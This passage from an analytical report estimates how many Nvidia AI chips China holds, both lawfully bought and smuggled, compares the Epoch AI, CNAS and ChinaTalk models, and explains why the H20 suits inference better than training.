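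Sales during and after the H20 ban of April to July 2025 suggest that buyers turn to smuggled chips when they lose a lawful alternative. The $1 billion of sales reported by the Financial Times took place during the ban. Epoch AI notes that demand for grey-market chips seemed to drop when Washington lifted the ban, though it may have recovered once Beijing blocked the H20. The ban's effect is hard to isolate, because dealers had only just begun to offer the B200, which some buyers would have wanted anyway.

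Epoch AI estimates that the 24,000 smuggled chips had about three-quarters of the combined arithmetic speed of the 380,000 H20s that Nvidia sold in the ten weeks before the ban, but only about a tenth of their memory speed. Smuggling could therefore make up for much of the lost training power but very little of the lost inference capacity.

### Universities and the military

Public bodies in China publish many of their purchases, so they are the easiest buyers to identify. For the New York Times investigation, C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated entities that bought restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022. Some were on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supporting China's military modernisation. Others were large universities or research laboratories.

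C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counts at least 56 chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, for an average of about 213,000 yuan each. The chips were often hidden in orders for many other products, and the sellers were often regional firms that Nvidia hadn't authorised. A state telecoms institute, for example, bought four A100s through a subsidiary of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a Supermicro server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. A purchase record alone doesn't prove smuggling, since an A100 sold in 2025 may have entered China lawfully before the ban.

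The People's Liberation Army (PLA) asks for Nvidia chips by name. Costello examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies, including shell firms and businesses that sell computing time. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite a PLA laboratory's May 2025 request for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Unlike A100s, H100s are very unlikely to have entered China lawfully, so this request is better evidence of demand for smuggled chips than a request for A100s would be.

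Jensen Huang responded that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them, but the requests show that some units want them. The requests do not show how many units received the chips, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot establish the scale of use. The known orders are tiny compared with the Guizhou data centre. But the PLA also uses models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it can benefit from chips it does not buy itself.

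### DeepSeek and other companies

Private buyers leave fewer records. In one case, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. The order was so large that Nvidia staff came to inspect the installation.

In the best-known allegation, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (December 2025) cited six people who said DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers allegedly installed the chips in data centres abroad, waited for the equipment suppliers to inspect them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about such "phantom datacenters", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched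 reports of smuggling*.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights, or internal numbers, of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. A model's weights start out as computer-generated values, and traces of those values survive training. The paper recovered these traces and searched for hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. Tests on physical Blackwell chips confirmed the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

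The result is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, but it doesn't prove that they were used for the training or show where they were. The result would be the same whether a company rented the chips lawfully in Malaysia or bought them in Shenzhen. Moonshot may have done both. According to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds.

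## How many Nvidia chips China holds

By the end of 2025, China had probably received about 2.4 million of Nvidia's main AI chips, four-fifths of them legally. The smuggled fifth may well have provided more than half of the total computing power, because smugglers deal in chips banned by the US, while most of the legal chips were slower H20s. The legal count is based on Nvidia's accounts and is fairly reliable, but the smuggled count depends on guesses about undiscovered schemes and could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

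### Lawful purchases

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up lawful sales by chip model, mostly from data that Epoch AI collected. The figures here are rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| All four Nvidia chips | 1,931,000 | 441,000 |
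| AMD chips | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

ChinaTalk is 90 per cent confident that the total lies between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty concerns the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share, whereas Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers. Epoch AI's sales data also begin in 2022, so the total may leave out A100s that Chinese companies bought earlier, such as High-Flyer's.

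Nvidia has never published the total number of H20s it sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from Epoch AI, estimates it from revenue. China accounted for about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and the paper assumes that H20s made up the same share of Nvidia's data-centre computing sales. Those sales were $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, which gives $13.3 billion of H20s, or 1.09 million chips at an average price of about $12,200. Nvidia then disclosed that it had sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in the weeks before the April 2025 ban, or about 400,000 chips at $11,400 each. The total is 1.49 million chips, equivalent to about 223,000 H100e at 0.15 H100e per chip.

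They also add up to $17.9 billion. This is almost certainly the source of Epoch AI's statement that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to around 220,000 H100e. The figure therefore counts deliveries. It would be far higher if it included orders, since Chinese companies reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025 alone. "Imported" is still slightly too strong. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so some of the last H20s could still have been in an assembler's factory when the ban came.

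The 13 per cent share is the weakest part of the calculation, but Nvidia's accounts limit how wrong it can be. Even if all $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in China that year had come from H20s, at the same prices the total up to the ban would have been about 1.8 million chips.

For 2024, Caijing counted 700,000 H20s, while SemiAnalysis counted more than one million. SemiAnalysis also counted more Chinese-made chips, 550,000 against Caijing's 300,000 from Huawei. Caijing's method probably misses some chips. According to ChinaTalk, Caijing based its count on investment by large technology companies, telecom operators and local governments, but ByteDance, one of the biggest H20 buyers, does not publish its capital spending. Caijing also counted chips put into operation, and published in November 2024, before the year's last deliveries. Nvidia's revenue fits SemiAnalysis's H20 count better.

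Replacing the 2024 estimate with Caijing's would leave about 1.1 million H20s and reduce the lawful Nvidia stock by about 59,000 H100e, or 13 per cent. The choice of estimate matters much more for inference, because H20s supply 85 per cent of the stock's total memory speed. The lawful Nvidia chips together have the arithmetic speed of 441,000 H100s but the memory speed of about 2.1 million.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports a much larger count for 2025. The research firm IDC estimates that suppliers shipped 4 million AI chips in China that year, 2.2 million of them Nvidia's. Most of those can't have been H20s, because 2.2 million H20s would have cost about $25 billion and Nvidia sold hardly any after April. IDC probably included cheaper cards that need no licence, and perhaps servers built from chips delivered earlier. Epoch AI's sales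 data leave out Nvidia's lower-end data-centre cards, so China's lawful stock is somewhat larger than the table shows.

China's lawful stock of Nvidia chips has grown only slowly since the ban. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 describes the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. About 50,000 H200s had probably reached the mainland by November 2026, adding about 11 per cent to the lawful stock, measured in H100e. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources placed in Hong Kong would more than double it, if that figure is right and Beijing lets them in.

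### Smuggled chips: counting what left the supply chain

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling with a Monte Carlo model, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the estimate is, and the median is the middle result.

The calculation begins with chips that prosecutors or journalists described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025. The cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI subtracts the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites from the 136,000 it imported, and counts the remaining 50,000 as missing.

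Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may have left the supply chain without reaching China. Other schemes have presumably gone unnoticed. To correct for both problems, Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate and that the authorities and the press have detected about 25 per cent of all diversion. It considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate.

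| Detection rate | Calculation | Smuggled H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.10 | 2,256,000 |
| 25 per cent | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 | 902,000 |
| 80 per cent | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.80 | 282,000 |

The results differ by a factor of eight, and no direct evidence supports any of the three detection rates. Epoch AI based its choice on estimates that investigators detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects chip diversion to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

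A rate of 25 per cent means that for every chip in the known cases, three more moved through schemes that nobody has reported. This is plausible for small traders but less so for buyers as large as Megaspeed, which Nvidia and its server makers would have known as major customers. If large schemes are easier to detect, dividing the chip counts in the two biggest cases by 0.25 overstates the total. But an investigation can stay secret for a long time. Epoch AI cites the long gap between the US government's hold on shipments to the Supermicro customer Company-1 and the public charges.

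The two big cases may also overlap. In April, Epoch AI thought Company-1 and Megaspeed were separate companies with different suppliers, but the December indictment links the two cases. If any chips appear in both, they are counted twice in the 282,000, and adjusting for the detection rate then multiplies the error by four.

The full model gives a median of about 530,000 H100e for this side of the estimate, well below the 902,000 from the simple calculation at the same detection rate, mainly because it discounts the two big cases individually before making the general corrections. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. At the midpoints of these ranges, Supermicro's contribution falls from 141,000 to 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed's from 111,000 to 56,000. This lowers the total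 for all cases to about 192,000, and the simple calculation then gives about 610,000. The rest of the gap would close if the model typically put Megaspeed's contribution closer to 30,000 H100e, which would be reasonable for a company that prosecutors have not charged.

### Smuggled chips: counting what dealers sold

Smuggled chips are diverted from a lawful supply chain and usually reach buyers in China through dealers, so counting dealers' sales should give roughly the same total as counting diversions. Epoch AI estimates dealers' sales by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

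The estimate for 2024 assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, in line with the press surveys, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Because these ranges include a few very large values at the top, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. That gives about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. The likely total is higher because of a few very large dealers.

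Reporters published fewer counts of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widens its range for that year to between 20 and 200 sellers. For the months of the H20 ban, it also allows for dealers as large as Gate of the Era, selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year.

Epoch AI also assumes that the whole market has good and bad years and that individual sellers vary around them. If sellers' volumes varied independently, high and low values would mostly cancel out and the total would look much too certain, while giving every seller the same volume would make the range far too wide. Finally, Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, since some users arrange their own imports, and scales up the total to include the rest.

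The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It is proportional to the number of sellers, so if half the apparent sellers were brokers offering somebody else's chips, it would fall to about 350,000.

### The combined estimate

Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because its quantities come from specific cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, or 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* still gave the same figures in November 2026.

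The blend comes out at 660,000, even though it favours 530,000 over 700,000, because the model averages random draws from the two methods, not their medians. For example, if each method were equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million, each would have a median of 500,000. Averaging one draw from each method would give nine equally likely results with a median of 850,000, because a single draw of 1.5 million lifts the average well above 500,000. Averaging also makes the extremes rarer. In this example, the chance of getting 200,000 falls from one in three to one in nine.

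The combined range is therefore narrower than either of the separate ones. That would be justified if the errors in the two methods were independent, but the methods partly rely on the same evidence. Five deals appear in both lists of cases, and some of the Supermicro servers may too. The true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch AI's range.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch AI took part of its method from an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) considers two smuggling routes into China. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers abroad and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large quantities from server makers and divert some of them. CNAS estimates that smugglers brought about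 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

A search of three Chinese marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS, which reports these figures, calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds its own simulation for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three, and its middle column shows the CNAS figures for 2024 and the ChinaTalk figures for 2025.

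| Period and unit | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's two-year total is 23 per cent higher in chips but 47 per cent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips were newer models. For 2024, it assumes that 83 per cent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s. CNAS assumes that about two-thirds were, and that the rest were mostly A100s, which count for a third as much. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were B200s or B300s, which count for more than two H100s each, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about a third. Epoch AI's assumption for 2025 is better supported, because the Financial Times found that the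 B200 was the most widely available model and the chips missing from Megaspeed seem to be mostly of the same generation.

In its total, ChinaTalk counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, although CNAS's own mix of chips makes them equivalent to only about 103,000. Correcting this would make the total about 415,000 H100e.

Chip counts are easy to confuse with figures in H100 equivalents (H100e). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This matches Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips, which are equivalent to 663,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is similar only by coincidence, because it is in H100e and represents fewer chips.

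Although the three estimates are of the same order of magnitude, they are weak confirmation of each other because they are not independent. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's result, and Epoch AI uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers. All three draw on the same few press investigations, so if reporters exaggerated the trade, all three estimates will be too high. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro charges became public.

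Customs records provide a more independent test. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consists of smuggled servers at about $34,000 a chip, it represents some 94,000 chips. Countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, and not every server contains AI chips. But smuggling would produce such a gap if smugglers hid the destination from Malaysia and declared the goods in China. Because the gap also covers only one route, a total of a few tens of thousands of smuggled chips is hard to believe, but the trade data are not precise enough to show whether the total is closer to 300,000 H100e or a million.

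### Adding the chips that China makes

Nvidia's chips are part of China's capacity. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied chips totalling 904,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of this, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but they are weak and total only about 70,000 H100e.

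Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. For 2024, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while most of the analysts surveyed by You and colleagues say 400,000 to 450,000. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Ascends of all kinds, while Epoch AI uses 800,000. In December 2025, McGuire treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate. IDC later counted about 812,000, which suggests that the assumption was close to correct.

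ChinaTalk counts each 910C at its advertised speed, 0.77 of an H100. DeepSeek's researchers measured 0.6, which would lower ChinaTalk's total by about 110,000 H100e.

The table combines ChinaTalk's figures for lawful imports and Chinese chips with Epoch AI's for smuggling. They describe roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful Nvidia and AMD chips | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
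| Smuggled chips | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1,593,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Total | 2,030,000 | – |

Smuggled chips make up about a third of the total and about 60 per cent of the Nvidia chips, with Epoch AI's range for the latter being 40 to 78 per cent. The total does not subtract chips that have worn out or broken. This matters most for smuggled chips, because Nvidia will not repair them, and for A100s that have been running since before the first ban.

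ChinaTalk's own total is higher, at 2.8 million H100e. It uses a lower figure for smuggling but adds about one million H100e that Chinese companies can rent abroad, which China does not hold. The rental figure is the least certain part of the total, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models, was also about 2.8 million. The two authors compared their results only after finishing, so the agreement is better evidence than a match between smuggling models. But ChinaTalk's first estimate has a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the close match must be partly luck.

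Chinese official figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025 (an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second). That equals about 800,000 H100s, since the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and an H100 performs 989 trillion such operations per second. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cites a claim in a government speech of 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s if it uses the same arithmetic. No known source could have supplied chips equivalent to another 800,000 H100s in six months, so the two official figures probably count different things. Owners of smuggled chips also have reason to leave them out of any official survey.

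### China's share of the world's capacity

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American cloud companies owned. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total of roughly 20 million.

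The 5 per cent figure counts only legally obtained Nvidia and AMD chips and Huawei's chips. Adding smuggled chips equivalent to 663,000 H100s raises it to about 9 per cent, and adding chips from smaller Chinese makers raises it to about 10. Epoch AI reached a similar result in October 2026 with a different method, which used customs records to trace where chips ended up. It found that since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power had gone to China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent to the United States. Much of the apparent doubling since April therefore reflects a change in what Epoch AI counted. By its April measure, China's share had been falling.

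Tao cites an older Epoch AI estimate that gives China roughly 15 per cent. Adding the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad to the chips in China produces a similar figure.

All these shares are based on arithmetic speed, which gives little weight to H20s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index, published in November 2026, that also compares chips by their memory and connections. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, compared with 2.6-fold by arithmetic speed. China's older H20s would count for more on such a measure, but so would the newest chips going to American data centres.

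China's share of the world's AI computing capacity is likely to shrink unless it can import far more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026 because it lacks fast memory. Even the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would equal only 3 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

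## Why the H20 suits inference better than training

About three-quarters of the main Nvidia chips that China bought lawfully are H20s, so the usefulness of that stock depends largely on what the H20 does well. The chip has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but 119 per cent of its memory speed, so how well it performs depends on the work. A language model does two quite different kinds of work each time it answers a request.

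### Prefill and decode

In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. It fetches each part of the model from memory once and uses it on all of those tokens. The arithmetic units rarely wait for data, so their speed determines how long prefill takes.

In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip fetches both the model and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation. It does little arithmetic with each number it fetches. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20* that chips typically use about 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity while generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training.

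Operators recover some of the unused capacity by batching, which means serving many users in the same step. A chip that writes one token for each of 30 users fetches the model once for all of them, and only the arithmetic grows thirtyfold.

A simple rule gives the minimum time for any step:

step time ≥ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory speed) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

The rule takes the longer of the two times, not their sum, because a well-programmed chip fetches the next numbers while it calculates with the previous ones. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) also calculates the sum, as a more pessimistic estimate for a chip that alternates between fetching and calculating.

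### A worked example

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (its internal numbers) and each takes up 8 bits, or one byte, so the model takes up 70 gigabytes. To process one token, the chip does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or about 140 billion operations in total.

With a single user, each decode step moves 70 gigabytes. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds for that at 4.0 terabytes per second, and an H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds at 3.35. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so it doesn't limit the speed. The H20 can therefore generate 57 tokens per second, compared with 48 for the H100.

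Each additional user in a batch adds 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic on the H20 but only 0.07 on the H100. The arithmetic takes as long as the memory traffic at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Beyond 37 users, adding more to the H20's batch makes every user wait longer without increasing the total number of tokens it produces per second. The H100 becomes faster than the H20 at about 45 users.

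| Users in the batch | H20: time per step | H20: tokens per second, all users | H100: time per step | H100: tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 57 | 20.9 ms | 48 |
| 32 | 17.5 ms | 1,830 | 20.9 ms | 1,530 |
| 100 | 47 ms | 2,110 | 20.9 ms | 4,790 |
| 295 | 140 ms | 2,110 | 20.9 ms | 14,100 |

The H20 does much worse at prefill. Reading an 8,000-token prompt takes 1.12 quadrillion operations, which take about 3.8 seconds on an H20 and about 0.6 seconds on an H100. The user sees no output until prefill is finished.

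IFP described the H20 in 2025 as 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, and Somala gives the same figure for peak output. That figure nearly matches the H20's advantage in memory speed. It is a fair description of decode, the stage that generates the output, for small batches, but the H20 is several times slower than the H100 when processing long prompts or serving a hundred people at once.

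### What the example leaves out

The example ignores the key-value cache. Each conversation has its own cache, which the chip must fetch separately, whereas it can fetch the model once for the whole batch. Long conversations therefore keep a chip waiting for memory even in large batches, which favours the H20. The cache also takes up memory. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left and an H20 has 26, so neither could hold 295 long conversations. In practice, operators spread a model over several chips, which then spend time exchanging results.

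A model's design can also affect whether memory or arithmetic matters more. According to Somala, DeepSeek's compression method shrinks the cache by more than 90 per cent. Short and medium-length conversations then depend more on arithmetic, where the H100 is stronger, while very long ones still depend on memory.

DeepSeek's models also have a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the model is divided into sub-networks called experts and each token uses only a few of them. Liu analyses a version with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 18. Memory traffic falls much less in a busy system, because different users' tokens need different experts, and a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87 per cent of them. Counting only the arithmetic done with the model's parameters, an H20 becomes limited by arithmetic at about 670 users instead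 of 37. Including the extra arithmetic for 8,000-token conversations lowers this to about 225. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that the H20 suits DeepSeek's models better than it suits the model in the example.

Real chips also fall short of their specifications. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured decode for a single user on four Nvidia chips and found that the H100 reached only 27 per cent of its peak memory speed, while the much slower L4 reached 81 per cent. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so each step was short and fixed delays took up much of it. The paper did not test the H20, but the H20's 19 per cent advantage in memory speed over the H100 could easily disappear on a small model if software delays dominate.

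### What engineers measured

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, runs its own AI services on large numbers of H20s. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group's engineers served DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, an eight-chip server could read 16,500 tokens per second, or write 5,700 per second if it did only decoding.

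Output levels off as users are added, much as the rule predicts. Each H20 generated 675 tokens per second with 32 users per chip and 714 with 48, so 50 per cent more users brought only 6 per cent more output. At 64 or 128 users per chip, the H20 could not meet the company's limits on how long users wait for each token.

One of Ant's tests shows the same shift from a memory limit to an arithmetic limit more directly. The engineers had the system guess several tokens ahead and the model check all the guesses in one step. Checking takes extra arithmetic, but each correct guess saves a read from memory. With a single user, the chip had arithmetic capacity to spare, and increasing the number of guesses raised output by 21 per cent, from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 users per chip, the same change cut output by 18 per cent because no spare capacity was left.

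LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on H100s of DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size as the model in Ant's test. Each eight-chip server processed about 50,300 input tokens per second and generated about 17,400 output tokens per second, although the output figure includes the simulated effect of guessing tokens ahead. Both figures are about three times Ant's, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the tests differ in cluster size, batch size and software.

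The H20s were only three times slower than the H100s at prefill, which is surprising because their peak arithmetic speed is 6.7 times lower. Based on 37 billion parameters per token, Ant's H20s used about half of their peak arithmetic speed, while the H100s used about a quarter of theirs. The H100s probably spent more time waiting for each other, because the H100 test spread prefill over four servers and Ant kept it on one. Comparing peak speeds therefore makes the H20 look worse than it was in use, even for prefill, the phase that suits it least.

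Ant's engineers repeated the exercise in 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) gives a top speed of 271 tokens per second for a single user on eight H20s, compared with a published 383.7 on Nvidia's B300. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although its peak arithmetic speed is about 46 times as high for the number formats involved. Its memory is 1.67 times as fast, much closer to the measured gap. Again, the two tests were not matched, and Ant used a version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 96. The 1.67 ratio implies that this version's memory is as fast as the H200's, so the standard H20 would be somewhat slower.

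Long documents are harder to process. Ant needed 32 H20s, in four servers, to read a million-token prompt in 43.7 seconds. Conversations of that length also fill the chips' memory. In Ant's high-output configuration, each chip could hold only four of them at a time and generated a total of 177 tokens per second, compared with 703 when it served 32 short conversations.

### Dividing the work between chips

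When the same chips handle both phases, each new prompt interrupts the answers already being generated. In the worked example, an 8,000-token prompt would occupy an H20 for longer than 200 decode steps. Many operators therefore run prefill on one group of servers and decode on another. The first group processes the prompt, builds the key-value cache and sends it over the network to the second, which generates the answer.

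The two groups do not need the same chips. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) recommends chips with fast arithmetic for prefill and chips with fast memory for decode, and proposes mixing chips from different manufacturers. A Chinese company with a few thousand H800s and many more H20s could use the H800s to read prompts and the H20s to write answers. For V4-Pro, Ant used H20s for both stages, with 96-gigabyte versions for prefill and 141-gigabyte versions for decode, where the caches need the space.

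ByteDance's *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits decode itself between two kinds of chip. It runs the part that reads the key-value cache on H20s and the experts on L40S chips, which have slow memory but cheap arithmetic. For the same hardware cost, it produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens as existing systems. At the paper's prices, an H20 offers 3.4 times the memory speed of an H800 for the same money but only 43 per cent of the arithmetic. The L40S offers over four times the H20's arithmetic for the same money, but the US export rule of October 2023 covers it, so Chinese companies can combine the two only if they already have L40S chips or can buy them on the grey market.

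Separating prefill from decode doesn't always improve performance. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated eight models on various Nvidia chips, not including the H20, with a fixed hourly budget. Separation helped all eight models when answers were far longer than prompts. When the two were about equal in length, it helped only four, and in the worst case it reduced performance to a hundredth. A company also has to balance its prefill and decode capacity. If users start sending longer prompts, the prefill servers fall behind while the decode servers run short of work.

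### H20s in training

Training is more like prefill than decode. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chips process all the tokens in a batch at once, first to make predictions and then to work out how to adjust the model, which easily keeps their arithmetic units busy. The H20's fast memory therefore helps little. Training DeepSeek's V3 takes 2,000 H800s about 58 days. At the same efficiency, 2,000 H20s would need more than a year, and 10,000 would need about 78 days.

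H20s can nevertheless train a large model. Tencent stated in its documentation for Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, that it had trained the model on H20s (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024, *Whack-a-Chip*). The published training code is consistent with this, as it splits the model's data across many chips in eight-chip servers with fast network links. The H20's large memory made some common space-saving techniques unnecessary. Hunyuan-Large is also a mixture-of-experts model, which reduces the arithmetic needed for training.

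Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can overcome limits on hardware. Their case is weaker than it looks, partly because they credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, which matches neither its arithmetic speed nor its memory speed. Tencent has not said how long the training took. IFP, which says only that Tencent "may have used" H20s, calculates that training would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to stay below the US threshold for a supercomputer. Hunyuan-Large shows that a company with enough H20s and enough time can train a competitive model, but not that doing so is economical.

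Reinforcement learning has since blurred the distinction between training and inference chips. Developers use this kind of training to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, and it can take most of the training time. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run on software-engineering tasks in which writing the attempts took 54 per cent of each step and adjusting the model took 23 per cent.

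Several Chinese teams have therefore used H20s to generate text and H800s to adjust the model. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens as the H800 for the same money, while the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient at training. The study then compared three clusters of similar cost, one with 32 H800s, one with 88 H20s and one with 24 of each. The mixed cluster finished the work at least 1.49 times as fast as the others. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The study also treats ByteDance's relative prices as hourly rents in dollars, but only their ratio affects the comparison.

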